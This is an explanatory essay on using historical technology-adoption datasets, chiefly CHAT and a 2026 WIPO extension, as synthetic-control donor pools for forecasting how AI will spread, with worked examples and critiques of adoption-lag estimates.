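# Historical Technology Datasets as Donor Pools for Forecasting AI

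## What a donor pool is and what it asks of historical data

Forecasting by analogy means predicting how a new technology will develop from the histories of earlier ones. Companies use it to estimate sales of products they have not yet launched. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) use it too, often informally, when they compare AI with electricity or the internet. A forecast can also use a composite analogue, which is a weighted average of several past technologies. The past cases available for the average form the donor pool. The term "donor pool" and a common way of setting the weights both come from synthetic control, a statistical method that economists developed to evaluate policies.

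All of this depends on records of when people began to use a technology, how many had it ten years later, or what it cost. The quality of those records limits the quality of any forecast from a mixture.

### Why mix several technologies

Chance events affect how any single technology spreads. In *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, a review of research on new products, Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014) warn that the precedent that looks closest may have spread at an unusual pace for reasons that will not recur. In one of their cases, managers forecasting satellite television subscriptions for 1994 to 1999 had to judge whether the pattern would look more like colour television in the 1960s or cable television in the 1980s. They picked cable, and the shape of the whole forecast depended on that choice.

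Averaging several precedents reduces the influence of any one product's peculiarities. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013) tested the effect in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales*. They fitted the Bass model, a standard S-shaped curve in which some buyers act on their own and others imitate earlier buyers, to 23 consumer electronics products with sales data from before 1995. They then used the fitted curves to forecast 21 later products. With one randomly chosen precedent, the typical error was 69% of a product's average annual sales. Using the single most similar precedent gave 65%, which was not a significant improvement. Using the five most similar gave 53%, the same as using all 23, and there was little improvement beyond five or six. Errors in real use would probably be larger, because the researchers took each new product's eventual market size from its actual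 sales.

Mixing helped, but the test gave no strong evidence that the five most similar products worked better than five drawn at random. This weakens the case for putting most of the effort into the weights, and it is a reason to examine closely what is in the pool.

Evidence from another field supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict decisions in eight real conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, while forecasts derived from analogies the experts had listed were right 46% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who listed at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, so the improvement can't be attributed to the number of analogies alone.

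### How synthetic control sets the weights

Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003, in a study of the economic effects of terrorism in Spain. A region or country rarely has a twin to compare it with. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, a guide for other researchers, argues that a combination of several often makes a better comparison than any one alone. The procedure is short:

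1. List the features of the new case that ought to predict the outcome, and measure the same features for every donor.
2. Find weights for the donors, none of them negative and all adding up to one, that bring the donors' average features as close as possible to those of the new case.
3. Apply the same weights to what happened to the donors later.

In symbols, X₁ is the list of feature values for the new case, X₀ is a table with one column of the same features for each donor, and W is the list of weights. The task is to minimise the distance between X₁ and X₀W:

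‖X₁ − X₀W‖ = √[ Σₕ vₕ (Xₕ₁ − Σⱼ wⱼXₕⱼ)² ], with every wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1

Here h indexes the features and j the donors. The constants vₕ set how much each feature matters. Most simply, researchers can choose them to put all the features on a common scale of variation. More carefully, they can test which values best predict a held-out period of past data. The estimate for a later time t is Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ, the weighted average of the donors' outcomes Y.

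Abadie's running example is German reunification in 1990. To estimate how income per head in West Germany would have developed without it, Abadie and two co-authors started from 16 other industrialised countries. The calculation gave Austria a weight of 0.42, the United States 0.22, Japan 0.16, Switzerland 0.11 and the Netherlands 0.09, and gave the other eleven zero. This synthetic West Germany had an average GDP per head of $15,802 in 1981–90, compared with $15,809 for the real one and $14,817 for Austria, the nearest single match. The method typically concentrates weight on a few donors. This makes the result easy to inspect, but an error in one donor's history can distort it substantially.

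Suppose, as an invented example, that technologies have scores for how much new infrastructure they need. Donor A scores 4 and took 10 years to spread. Donor B scores 8 and took 30 years. A new case scores 5. Weights of 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B reproduce the new case's score, since 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5, and the forecast is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30 = 15 years. If the dataset is wrong and B actually took 40 years, the corrected forecast is 17.5 years.

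If the new case scores 3 instead, no mixture of A and B can match it, because any average of 4 and 8 with non-negative weights lies between 4 and 8. The case is outside the range of values that mixtures of the donors can reach (technically, their convex hull). A computer will still return an answer. *Caliper Synthetic Matching* (2024) explains that the weights then give the point in the range closest to the new case. In this example, all the weight goes to A and the forecast is 10 years, even though A does not match the new technology. A straight line through A and B would give 5 years, but this requires weights of 1.25 and −0.25 and extends the pattern beyond any case on record.

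A new case normally falls outside the donors' range when it is compared on many features rather than one, because a combination of donors has to match it on all of them at once. *Synthetic Control* (2026), a geometric treatment of the method, calls this the usual case. A small gap may be tolerable. West Germany was slightly out of range, with inflation of 2.6% against 3.5% for its synthetic version. When the gap is large, Abadie advises against using the method. Goodwin and colleagues are similarly cautious in their review, writing that for radical innovations the chance of finding a precedent with a similar pattern may be too low for analogies to be worth using. How far AI lies from the recorded technologies has to be judged from the datasets themselves.

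A mixture of donors that matches the new case perfectly can also mislead. If every technology scoring below 7 spreads in 10 years and every one above 7 in 30, the new case that scored 5 will take 10 years, but the mixture still gives 15. Kellogg, Mogstad and colleagues (2020) state in *Combining Matching and Synthetic Controls to Trade off Biases* that averaging very different donors is safe only if the outcome changes in a straight line with the features. Copying only the nearest donors avoids this problem, but even those may not match the new case closely. Kellogg and colleagues propose blending the two methods.

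### From evaluating policies to forecasting AI

Policy evaluations compare units in the same calendar year, such as West Germany and Austria in 1985. A forecaster of AI has to align technologies by age instead, comparing the tenth year of one with the tenth year of another.

Amjad, Misra and colleagues did this for cricket in *mRSC* (2019), forecasting the rest of an innings from a collection of more than 4,700 innings aligned ball by ball. Their version of the method tracks several measures at once and, unlike the original, allows negative weights. With 60% of an innings played, the median error was 2.7% for the score five overs (30 balls) ahead and 5.1% for twenty overs ahead. Restricting the pool to innings by the same team made the forecasts worse, which gives some reason to look beyond the obvious relatives of a new case. But cricket innings are far more uniform than technologies. Each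 starts at a known moment, lasts at most 300 balls in this form of the game, and has thousands of predecessors played under much the same rules.

Aligning technologies by age also removes a protection against shared shocks. A recession that hits all the countries in a study does little harm, because a well-chosen synthetic control goes through it too. Past technologies went through recessions and wars at different ages, so the effects don't cancel out. The pace of change has also shifted. In the electronics test, Goodwin and colleagues found that imitation among buyers was stronger for the products launched after 1995, even after they allowed for the shorter sales records. Forecasts based on the older products could not have accounted for this.

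The weighted average also has a different meaning in AI forecasting. For West Germany, it estimates how the country would have developed without reunification, which nobody could observe, and the gap between the real and synthetic country is the effect of reunification. AI forecasting has no such counterfactual to estimate, so the weighted average is itself the forecast, and its error can be measured once the outcome is known.

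A forecaster can test the procedure on past data without waiting for new outcomes. Abadie describes a check in which researchers pretended that German reunification happened in 1980 and found that the synthetic country still tracked the real one until 1990. The equivalent for technologies is to treat each donor in turn as new and forecast it from the others.

A new technology has only a short history to match. Abadie notes that with few early observations a close fit may be luck, and that a larger pool makes lucky fits easier to find. Amjad and colleagues partly address this by matching on several measures together. For weekly sales at Walmart stores, this cut the error by a factor of five to seven when very little early data was available.

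### What a usable dataset must contain

A dataset can serve as a donor pool for a new technology if it has a common outcome, a start date for each technology, comparable features, early years as well as late ones, and failures as well as successes.

A common outcome means that every donor's history is in the same units. The most common mistake is to mix extensive and intensive measures. An extensive measure is the share of potential adopters who have adopted a technology, and an intensive measure is how much of the technology is in use, such as machines per person or output made with it. Once every household has a television, the extensive measure stops at 100%, but the number of sets per person can keep rising for decades. Marketing researchers similarly distinguish adoptions, which count each customer once, from sales, which include second sets and replacements. Abadie also points out that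 because the weights add up to one, quantities that grow with the size of a country need to be converted first, for instance to amounts per person.

The starting point needs a date because technologies cannot be aligned by age without one, and the choice of date can move a forecast by years. Goodwin and colleagues cite research finding that really new consumer durables took an average of ten years after launch to take off. If donor A's 10 years were counted from take-off and donor B's 30 years from invention, the forecast of 15 years would not be measured from either event.

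Features must be measured on the same scale for every donor, and the forecaster must be able to score the new case on them before its outcome is known. They also have to predict the outcome in question, which is difficult. The electronics test used 13 characteristics, including portability and the number of days an average earner had to work to buy the product, but they did little to identify better precedents. *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models* (2026), which weights past products by similarity, acknowledges that products with similar descriptions need not have similar sales curves.

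A feature may also predict how far a technology spreads without predicting how fast. In *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*, Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 65 consumer technologies on qualities such as usefulness and ease of use. The average error in predicted ownership was 14.4 percentage points with the product's age alone, 12.0 with ratings from people, and 7.1 with ratings from the AI model Claude Opus 4.7. The ratings did not help to predict how ownership changed between 2022 and 2025, but this was a short period in which ownership of most of the technologies barely changed.

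A donor's early years matter because a new technology has only its own early years to compare with them. Statisticians missed these years most often, since few people count a product that hardly anyone owns. A series that begins late makes the rise look quicker than it was and can lead to large underestimates of the time from launch to peak sales. A series that stops early makes the fitted curve exaggerate the role of imitation. Forecasters therefore have to choose between old donors, which have complete histories but spread under very different conditions, and recent donors, whose histories are unfinished.

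Pools tend to consist of survivors, because a product that flopped seldom leaves a sales history long enough to fit a curve to. The electronics test started from a database of 97 products. The researchers dropped those with no recorded sales, as well as possible precedents with fewer than five annual figures or with sales that no sensible Bass curve would fit. These rules are reasonable for fitting curves, but they will also remove many flops. An average of survivors gives the time a technology takes to spread if it spreads at all. Suppose a technology C also scored 5 and never caught on. A pool without C would still give an estimate of 15 years, with no indication that the technology being forecast might never catch on.

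### The kinds of record that exist

Adoption records count users, machines or output, by country, household or workplace. They come closest to what most people mean by the spread of a technology, but the difference between extensive and intensive measures causes the most trouble in these records. Cost records track the price of a unit of, for example, electricity or computing, from year to year or as production accumulates. Performance records track what a technology can do, such as how fast an aircraft flies or how much energy a battery holds. A forecaster can average adoption curves with each other, or rates of cost decline with each other, but averaging a share of households with a percentage fall in price gives a meaningless number.

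Some researchers have also collected discontinuities, or jumps, in which a technological measure leapt ahead of its earlier trend. They measure the size of each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. A list of jumps has no curve to average, but it can be used to estimate how often progress jumps ahead of its trend and by how much.

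## CHAT: counts of technology use by country and year

The Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology dataset (CHAT) contains yearly figures on how much countries used particular technologies. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn built it to study how far technology explains why some countries produce so much more than others from similar amounts of labour and capital. *The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) lists 104 technologies in 161 countries. Records for some of the oldest technologies, such as steamships, go back to the early nineteenth century, though the early figures often skip years.

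Health care accounts for 44 of the 104 technologies and transport for 19. Agriculture, telecommunications and textiles have eight each, steel seven, finance five and tourism two. The remaining three are electricity production, personal computers and internet users. Comin and Hobijn group these separately as general purpose technologies, which are used across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions.

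The total of 104 overstates the variety of technologies, because many series measure the same technology in different ways. Five of the transport series are about railways, and ten are about ships, giving the number and tonnage of vessels in five overlapping categories. A forecaster who averaged five shipping series would still be relying on the history of one industry. Many of the health series each count one type of operation, such as hip replacements. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, supplied 41 of the 44 health series.

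CHAT grew out of HCCTA, a smaller dataset that accompanied Comin and Hobijn's 2004 paper, *Cross-country technology adoption*. HCCTA covers more than 20 technologies in 23 leading industrial economies from 1788 to 2001. The two datasets are easy to confuse because the web address printed in the 2009 CHAT paper now leads to the HCCTA page of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), while the CHAT files are in NBER's directory for the 2009 paper.

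Descriptions of CHAT also differ on its last year. Comin and Hobijn give 2003. The website DataHub, which redistributes the file as *Historical Adoption of Technology (CHAT)*, gives 2008, and lists the first year as both 1750 and 1800. The year to rely on is 2003, because the dated sources in Comin and Hobijn's paper were all published by 2007 and can't contain figures for 2008. Individual series may run slightly longer, since Kenny and Yang (2022), who updated the dataset in *Technology and Development*, found railway figures up to 2004. Either way, CHAT ends before smartphones became common and covers only the early years of the internet.

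### Machines, output and users

Each series in CHAT counts one of three things:

- **Capital goods**, meaning the equipment in use, such as the tonnage of sailing ships or the number of tractors.
- **Output**, meaning how much people made or did with a technique, such as tons of steel from blast-oxygen furnaces or the number of telegrams sent.
- **Users**, such as the number of households that subscribe to cable television.

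Most measures in CHAT are intensive. Earlier research on the spread of technologies usually relied on extensive measures, which are shares of adopters. The classic example is a 1957 study by the economist Zvi Griliches of how hybrid corn spread among American farmers.

Comin and Hobijn accept that shares are easier to interpret, but see several problems with them. Calculating a share requires deciding who counts as a potential adopter, and that group can grow as the technology improves. It also requires surveys of individual farms, firms or households, which exist for few countries and few years. Most importantly for economists, a share leaves out how heavily each adopter uses the technology. A company counts as an adopter whether one employee uses the technology or all of them do, as Comin and Mestieri (2014) point out in *Technology Diffusion*. They cite research on cotton mills around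 1910, which found that most of the difference in productivity between countries came from how intensively the mills used their spindles and looms, which a record of which mills had spindles would not show.

Intensive measures avoid these problems, but they are harder to interpret. For instance, the number of card payments per person equals the share of people who have cards multiplied by the average number of payments per cardholder. Ten payments per person could mean that 10% of people make 100 payments each or that 50% make 20 each, and the first country would have far more potential adopters left. Many of CHAT's series also do not follow the S-curve familiar from adoption shares.

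One response is to fit an economic model to each series and use the series' shape to estimate when the technology arrived in that country. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimates adoption lags this way. Two simpler conversions don't require an economic model.

### Putting the series on one scale

Kilowatt-hours and tractors have no common unit. Comin and Hobijn's simplest remedy is to divide each figure by population and take the logarithm. A change of unit, say from kilowatt-hours to megawatt-hours, then shifts every country's figure by the same amount. Subtracting the average for all countries in the same year removes that shift:

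d(i,c,t) = ln[X(i,c,t) / N(c,t)] − m(i,t)

Here X is the amount of technology i in use in country c in year t, N is the population, and m is the average of the logarithms across countries. Researchers usually do the subtraction inside a regression by including a separate constant for each technology in each year.

Suppose three countries have 1, 10 and 100 computers per thousand people. Their scores are −2.3, 0 and 2.3. If each country has ten times as many computers a decade later, the scores do not change. The method therefore suits research on why some countries are ahead of others, and Comin and Hobijn used it to estimate how lobbying affects adoption. It is unsuitable for forecasting one technology from another because it removes the average path over time, which is what the forecaster wants to use.

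The other conversion expresses differences in years. A country's usage lag is the number of years since the United States last had the level of use that the country has now. In an example from Fink, Menéndez and Raffo's *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Vietnam's use of personal computers reached the American level of 1980 in 1994, a usage lag of 14 years.

American records seldom contain exactly the level required. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *World Technology Usage Lags*, therefore draw a straight line between the two nearest observations:

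τ = s₁ + (s₂ − s₁) × (X − X₁) / (X₂ − X₁), and usage lag = t − τ

X is the other country's level in year t. X₁ and X₂ are the American levels just below and just above it, in years s₁ and s₂, and τ is the estimated year of the match. Suppose, as an invented example, that the United States had 8 computers per thousand people in 1979 and 12 in 1981. A country with 10 per thousand in 1994 matches the year 1979 + 2 × (10 − 8)/(12 − 8) = 1980, so its lag is 14 years. Where the American series starts late, the researchers set American use to zero in the year of invention and interpolate from there.

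The lag also depends on whether technology use is measured per person or relative to GDP. Fink and colleagues describe the Vietnamese example as computers per person, but their chart plots computers relative to GDP. Vietnam had much less GDP per person than the United States, so the same number of computers per unit of GDP meant far fewer per person. If the 14-year lag comes from the chart, the lag in computers per person must be longer, though it could not exceed 21 years because Comin and colleagues date the personal computer to 1973. The examples Comin and colleagues give all use amounts per person. Spain in 2002 had as many personal computers per person as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years, and Uruguay in 1990 produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years.

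Comin and colleagues calculated usage lags for ten technologies that were modern when measured and had data for at least 95 countries. The last column of the table shows the average lag divided by the technology's age.

| Technology | Year measured | Countries | Age (years) | Average usage lag (years) | Lag as share of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephones | 1970 | 108 | 94 | 63 | 67% |
| Electricity | 1970 | 124 | 88 | 52 | 59% |
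| Tractors | 1970 | 130 | 76 | 47 | 62% |
| Cars | 1990 | 127 | 105 | 66 | 63% |
| Trucks and other commercial vehicles | 1990 | 98 | 105 | 59 | 56% |
| Air passengers | 1990 | 102 | 87 | 34 | 39% |
| Air cargo | 1990 | 96 | 87 | 27 | 31% |
| Personal computers | 2002 | 127 | 29 | 18 | 62% |
| Internet | 2002 | 123 | 19 | 9 | 47% |
| Mobile phones | 2002 | 145 | 29 | 8 | 28% |

A lag cannot be longer than the technology has existed, and Comin and colleagues warn that this alone might explain why newer technologies seem to have much shorter lags (18 years for personal computers, against 66 for cars). It largely explains the difference for computers, since the average country trailed the United States by 62% of the personal computer's lifetime and 63% of the car's. Mobile phones are better evidence of faster spread. Aviation's lags are short partly because civil flying did not grow rapidly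 until after 1945, even in the United States.

Usage lags work badly where the United States is not the leader. In 2002, 32 of the 145 countries had more mobile phones per person than the United States, which had never reached their level. Comin and colleagues recorded these lags as zero, although in effect they were negative.

### Splices, borders and decline

Most of CHAT's series keep the figures from their original source. Comin and Hobijn adjusted older figures to fit newer ones where a definition changed or where they had to join two sources. Danish shipping figures, for example, leave out ferries and fishing vessels until 1831 and include them afterwards. Both versions exist for 1831, so they used that year to adjust the earlier figures. This removes a false jump in the fleet's size, but it implicitly assumes that ferries and fishing vessels had always made up the same share of the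 fleet.

Kenny and Yang faced similar problems when they extended the data to 2020. For steel, their new figures differed from CHAT's by about 47% in the 14 cases where both covered the same country and year, and they discarded CHAT's. Part of the gap may come from their own calculation, because the total they computed from CHAT left out steel from open-hearth and electric-arc furnaces. For air travel, CHAT records kilometres flown by passengers and the newer source records the number of passengers, so they could not combine the two into one series. CHAT's definitions also need checking, since the entry for cataract surgery mistakenly repeats the definition of a heart procedure.

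Border changes also affect the figures. When one successor state kept most of the territory, Comin and Hobijn treated it as the same country throughout. Russia therefore continues the Soviet Union's series, and Germany continues West Germany's. A sudden change in the number of German cars around 1990 may reflect the new border. Dividing by population helps, but does not remove the change if people in the added territory had fewer cars per person. When a country split into roughly equal parts, as Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia did, the whole and the parts appear as separate countries, so each has a shorter series.

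The most serious trap for a forecaster is that many series continue into a technology's decline. Sailing ships gave way to steam, and newer furnaces replaced the Bessemer process for making steel. Using an early version of CHAT, Comin and Mestieri report that 15 of 115 technologies showed signs of obsolescence, including hospital beds and cheques. An S-curve fitted to such a series can have a negative speed of adoption. Comin and Hobijn suggest three ways to cut the series off:

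- **Stop when the replacement is invented.** This is simple, but poor countries often adopt an old technology long after its successor exists, so the cut would remove years in which it was still spreading.
- **Stop when differences between countries settle down.** A stable pattern suggests that the technology has finished spreading. It is hard to identify when a sample includes both rich and poor countries.
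- **Stop at each country's own peak.** This allows for different timing, and needs nothing beyond the series itself.

Ending a series at the country's own peak is the most practical choice, but the cut can come too early if a war or recession caused a temporary high. It also makes the peak look like a natural ceiling. The number of sailing ships stopped growing because steamships were better, so the peak is weak evidence of how many sailing ships countries would otherwise have wanted. A forecaster who uses the truncated curve also loses evidence of how long a successful technology stays in use before something replaces it.

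### Longer and wider compilations

Kenny and Yang extended CHAT to more recent years and added more consumer technologies and vaccines. The later years did not fill the gaps in country coverage, and they excluded much of the combined data from their analysis because they required figures that spanned at least 20 years and covered enough countries, including poor ones.

*Comprehensive national-level technology adoption dataset (1720-2022)* (Tankwa, 2025) combines 32 international data collections covering 292 territories. Its data start several decades earlier than CHAT's and end almost two decades later. For forecasting, the accompanying file on the technologies may be more useful than the extra years, because it gives each technology's sector and the year and country of its invention. CHAT's list of variables has no invention dates, so users have to find them elsewhere before aligning technologies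 by age, as Comin and colleagues did for their ten.

Combining 32 collections also makes conflicting definitions more likely. The 292 territories far outnumber today's countries, so the list must include dependencies, former states or groups of countries, and adding them up could count some people twice. The data end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they can supply precedents for the current wave of AI but contain almost no record of it.

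### What CHAT can contribute to a comparison with AI

The obvious donors for AI are the three general purpose technologies, but CHAT measures each differently. It measures electricity by output, counts computers as capital goods, and counts the internet's users. A forecaster should therefore decide what to predict about AI before choosing donors measured in the same way. The internet series is comparable with a count of people who use AI, while the computer series is closer to a count of specialised AI chips in use. CHAT counts a personal computer from 1983 and a far more powerful one from 2003 as one unit each, so a comparable chip count would also have to ignore quality.

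Usage lags allow comparison between technologies measured in different units, but they still depend on how old each technology was when measured. The average lags are 52 years for electricity, 18 for personal computers and 9 for the internet. Their mean is about 26 years, much longer than ChatGPT has existed. The technologies were 88, 29 and 19 years old when Comin and colleagues measured them. A fair comparison would use lags at the same age. This is possible for computers and the internet, but few countries published figures for electricity in 1892, when it was ten years old.

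CHAT also has no features for matching AI with earlier technologies. It gives each country's population, GDP and school enrolment, but not how much training or new infrastructure a technology required. A forecaster has to collect those features separately to calculate synthetic control weights. The dataset includes few failures. Sailing ships and Bessemer steel declined only after decades of wide use, and technologies that never caught on rarely entered the statistical yearbooks that Comin and Hobijn used.

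The evidence is strongest on which countries adopt early and which adopt late. Across pairs of series, the average correlation between countries' usage lags is 0.79. The countries furthest behind in electricity in 1950 were mostly also furthest behind in personal computers in 2002 (correlation 0.82). In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (2006), Comin and colleagues similarly find that countries rank in much the same order from one technology to the next, and that gaps between countries have closed about three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. A composite of earlier technologies could therefore help to predict where AI use will be lowest, even if it is little help in predicting how fast use will grow in the United States.

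Much of this pattern may reflect income. Usage lags have an average correlation of 0.76 with lags in GDP per person. *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026) uses Comin and Hobijn's data to show that richer countries sent more telegrams per person in 1900 and had more telephones per person in 1950. To test whether the technology records add anything beyond income, a forecaster can predict each country's internet use in 2002 from its earlier use of electricity, telephones and computers, then compare the errors with those from predictions based on income alone.

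## Adoption lags estimated from CHAT and its 2026 extension

An adoption lag is the estimated number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. CHAT often does not show the arrival, because many of its series begin years later. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, therefore inferred the date from how use grew afterwards. Across 15 technologies and 166 countries, they estimated an average lag of 45 years. Like usage lags, adoption lags are measured in years, so a forecaster can average them directly.

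### Inferring arrival from later growth

The method treats a technology as a succession of versions. The first few versions of the tractor greatly widen what farmers can do, while the fiftieth adds little. Growth in use is therefore fastest just after the technology arrives and then slows towards a steady trend. If growth is slowing faster in one of two otherwise identical countries, the model implies that the technology arrived there more recently.

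With its symbols simplified, the equation that Comin and Mestieri estimate is:

ln Y = a + b + ln G + β₂t + β₃[0.3 ln(t − τ − D) − 0.7 ln(G/L)] + e

Y is the amount of the technology in use, or the output made with it, in one country in year t. The other terms are:

- a: conditions that affect all technologies alike, such as the general efficiency of the economy. Comin and Mestieri estimate a value for each decade, separately for Western and other countries.
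- b: a constant for each technology in each country, which sets the height of the curve.
- ln G: the logarithm of GDP, because larger economies use more of everything.
- β₂t: steady growth as the technology improves, at the same rate in every country.
- t − τ − D: the number of years since arrival, where τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag.
- ln(G/L): the logarithm of GDP per person, which stands in for wages. Higher wages make it more expensive to produce with the technology.
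- β₃: how strongly use responds to productivity and cost, again the same in every country.
- e: the error.

The figure 0.3 reflects how easily one version can replace another, and 0.7 is labour's share of income. Both come from other research.

The adoption lag affects the curve's shape only through ln(t − τ − D). This term's contribution to growth is proportional to 1 divided by the years since the technology arrived, so it halves each time that number of years doubles. If a technology's growth above trend halves between 1950 and 1960, the technology arrived in 1940. If growth above trend instead takes from 1950 to 1990 to halve, the technology arrived in 1910.

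The 2008 draft of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) illustrates adoption lags with steam and motor ships, which it dates from an American patent of 1788. The estimated arrival is 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The curve fits Japan poorly because the Second World War destroyed almost all of the country's merchant fleet, which the model cannot represent.

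The researchers first estimate β₂ and β₃ from countries with long, reliable records, then apply them to all other countries. Comin and Hobijn used the United States alone, and Comin and Mestieri generally used the United States, Britain and France. This is a problem when a technology has declined in the reference country but is still spreading elsewhere, as with passenger railways and the telegraph. When Comin and Mestieri let β₃ differ between countries, they could not reject the shared value in 94% of cases. This is weak support for a shared value where data are noisy, but the lags estimated this way resembled the original ones, with a typical correlation of 0.78 within a technology.

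The second measure, intensity of use, comes from the height of the curve. Long after a technology arrives, the logarithm hardly changes, and countries' curves run roughly parallel after adjusting for income. A country with a lower curve uses the technology less intensively. Comin and Mestieri divide the gap in b between a country and the average of 17 Western countries by β₃, then add a small correction for countries that use older versions because they adopted late. The result reflects all lasting influences on a given technology in a given country, such as taxes or, for cars, a shortage of roads.

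Fitting an S-curve to each series would be simpler, but Comin and Mestieri reported in 2014 that a logistic curve fit 53% of 3,921 usable series poorly.

### The 2026 extension

Fink and colleagues extended the work for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. They added electric cars, solar power, wind power and three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G) to Comin and Mestieri's 25 technologies. The extended dataset covers 31 technologies and 139 countries, though few countries have data for every technology. The mean lag is 41 years, close to the 42 years in Comin and Mestieri's sample.

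| Technology | Invention date used | Countries kept, of those with data | Mean lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 25 of 34 | 117 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 38 of 63 | 119 |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 of 139 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 73 of 118 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 60 of 121 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 35 of 62 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 21 of 26 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 63 of 64 | 14 |
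| Mobile phones | 1973 | 71 of 73 | 14 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 32 of 53 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 43 of 45 | 6 |
| 2G | 1991 | 23 of 110 | 8 |
| 3G | 2001 | 43 of 87 | 7 |
| 4G | 2009 | 32 of 54 | 2 |
| All 31 technologies | | 1,275 of 2,233 | 41 |

The paper's abstract gives a lag of 15 years for technologies invented after 2000. This does not match the paper's results, where the only such technologies are 3G and 4G, with mean lags of 7 and 2 years.

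### What the discarded estimates may hide

Only 57% of the technology–country pairs gave estimates that Fink and colleagues considered plausible and precise. They rejected an estimate as implausible if it put the technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention, and as imprecise if the lag was not statistically significant at the 5% level (less than about twice its standard error).

The second rule tends to remove short lags, which raises the averages. A lag of 50 years passes with a standard error of 25 years, but a lag of 2 years passes only if its standard error is about 1 year or less. Comin and Hobijn instead based the allowed standard error on the technology's age, regardless of the lag's length. They allowed about 15 years for steamships and 4.5 for the internet.

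Other losses are harder to assess. Comin and Hobijn attribute implausible estimates to noisy data, to series that begin long after the technology arrived, and to war or decolonisation disrupting the usual pattern of growth. Dropping the late-starting series probably removes early adopters, which would raise the average lag, while dropping the disrupted series removes some poor countries, which would probably lower it. Comin and Hobijn suspect that missing estimates for older technologies make poor countries look like faster adopters than they were. Their results were similar when they added back the imprecise estimates, but there were only about 50 of those, compared with 394 implausible ones.

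The losses are also uneven. Almost every country with data on personal computers stayed in the sample, but only a fifth of those with data on 2G did. A composite that weights both technologies equally would combine an average from many countries with one from 23.

Some of the estimates that passed may reflect when record-keeping began. The data on electric cars start in 2010, 37 years after the chosen invention date of 1973. The median lag is also 37 years, and the middle 80% of countries lie between 36 and 38. The median lag equals the 99th percentile for both tractors (69 years) and fertiliser (51 years), and both lags imply arrival in 1961.

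The equation probably explains this. Its logarithm is defined only if a technology arrived before the first observation, so the estimated arrival can't be later than the start of the series. When growth slows sharply from the outset, the best-fitting date will be close to this limit. The 4G estimates may have the same problem, because the median lag of 3 years implies arrival in 2012, when the 4G data begin.

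These patterns undermine the usual description of an adoption lag. In WIPO's 2026 report on how technologies spread, Fink and colleagues define the lag as the time from invention to a country's "first recorded adoption", but the model finds the date that best fits the whole curve. For at least a tenth of the countries with a usable 4G estimate, that date falls before 4G was invented.

### How much depends on the technology and the country

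Fink and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in lags they could explain by giving each technology and each country its own average effect. Together, these effects explain 71.67% of the variance:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Technology alone | 43.93% |
| Country alone | 13.55% |
| Shared between technology and country | 14.19% |
| Unexplained | 28.33% |

The shared part arises because countries have data on different technologies. If a country's usable series are mostly about old technologies, its long average lag could be due to the country or to the technologies. The paper's text wrongly attributes the last 28%, which is the unexplained remainder, to this overlap. Comin and Hobijn described the same breakdown correctly for their smaller set of technologies, where 17% remained unexplained.

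The unexplained part is large in practice. The paper's figures imply a typical error of about 19 years even for someone who knows a technology's average lag and a country's usual adoption speed. Someone forecasting AI knows less, because the technology effect is an average of observed lags, which a new technology does not have yet. The forecaster has to predict that effect from features such as cost or infrastructure.

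Country effects can mislead too, because how quickly a country adopts technology can change. Hong Kong, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore often adopted technologies invented before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but they adopted those invented since 1950 about as fast as rich OECD countries.

### Network coverage is not use

The three mobile-network series count people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. A 4G lag of 2 years therefore measures how soon operators built networks, while a computer lag of 14 years measures how soon people got computers. The equivalent measure for AI would count everyone who could open a chatbot, and its lag would be extremely short.

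The model also does not account for the upper limit on coverage. Once a network reaches everyone, the series stops growing, and the model treats this slowdown as an effect of the time since arrival.

The choice of measure affects estimates of intensity even more. Fink and colleagues report that developing economies use 2G at 110% of the intensity of advanced economies, 3G at 98% and 4G at 135%, and interpret this as poorer countries leapfrogging older technology. The data don't show how much anyone used a network, so they can't support that conclusion. The paper's average relative intensities for mobile phones and the internet are much lower, at about 43% and 44%.

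The same problem affects the finding that gaps in intensity have begun to close. Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries caught up in how soon they adopted technologies but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. Fink and colleagues find the same widening gap for technologies invented before 1990, but their evidence that the widening has reversed since then comes entirely from 2G, 3G and 4G.

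Their headline figure, that developing economies use technologies at 53% of the intensity of advanced ones, also needs correcting because it averages over all countries, including the advanced economies. Excluding those gives about 43%.

### The choice of invention date

In the equation's curvature term, the invention date and the lag appear only as a sum, which is the arrival date. Moving the invention date ten years earlier therefore lengthens the estimated lag by ten years and leaves the estimated arrival unchanged. For example, Comin and Mestieri dated synthetic fibre to 1931 and found a mean lag of 29 years, while Fink and colleagues dated it to 1924 and found 37. The implied arrival dates differ by only one year.

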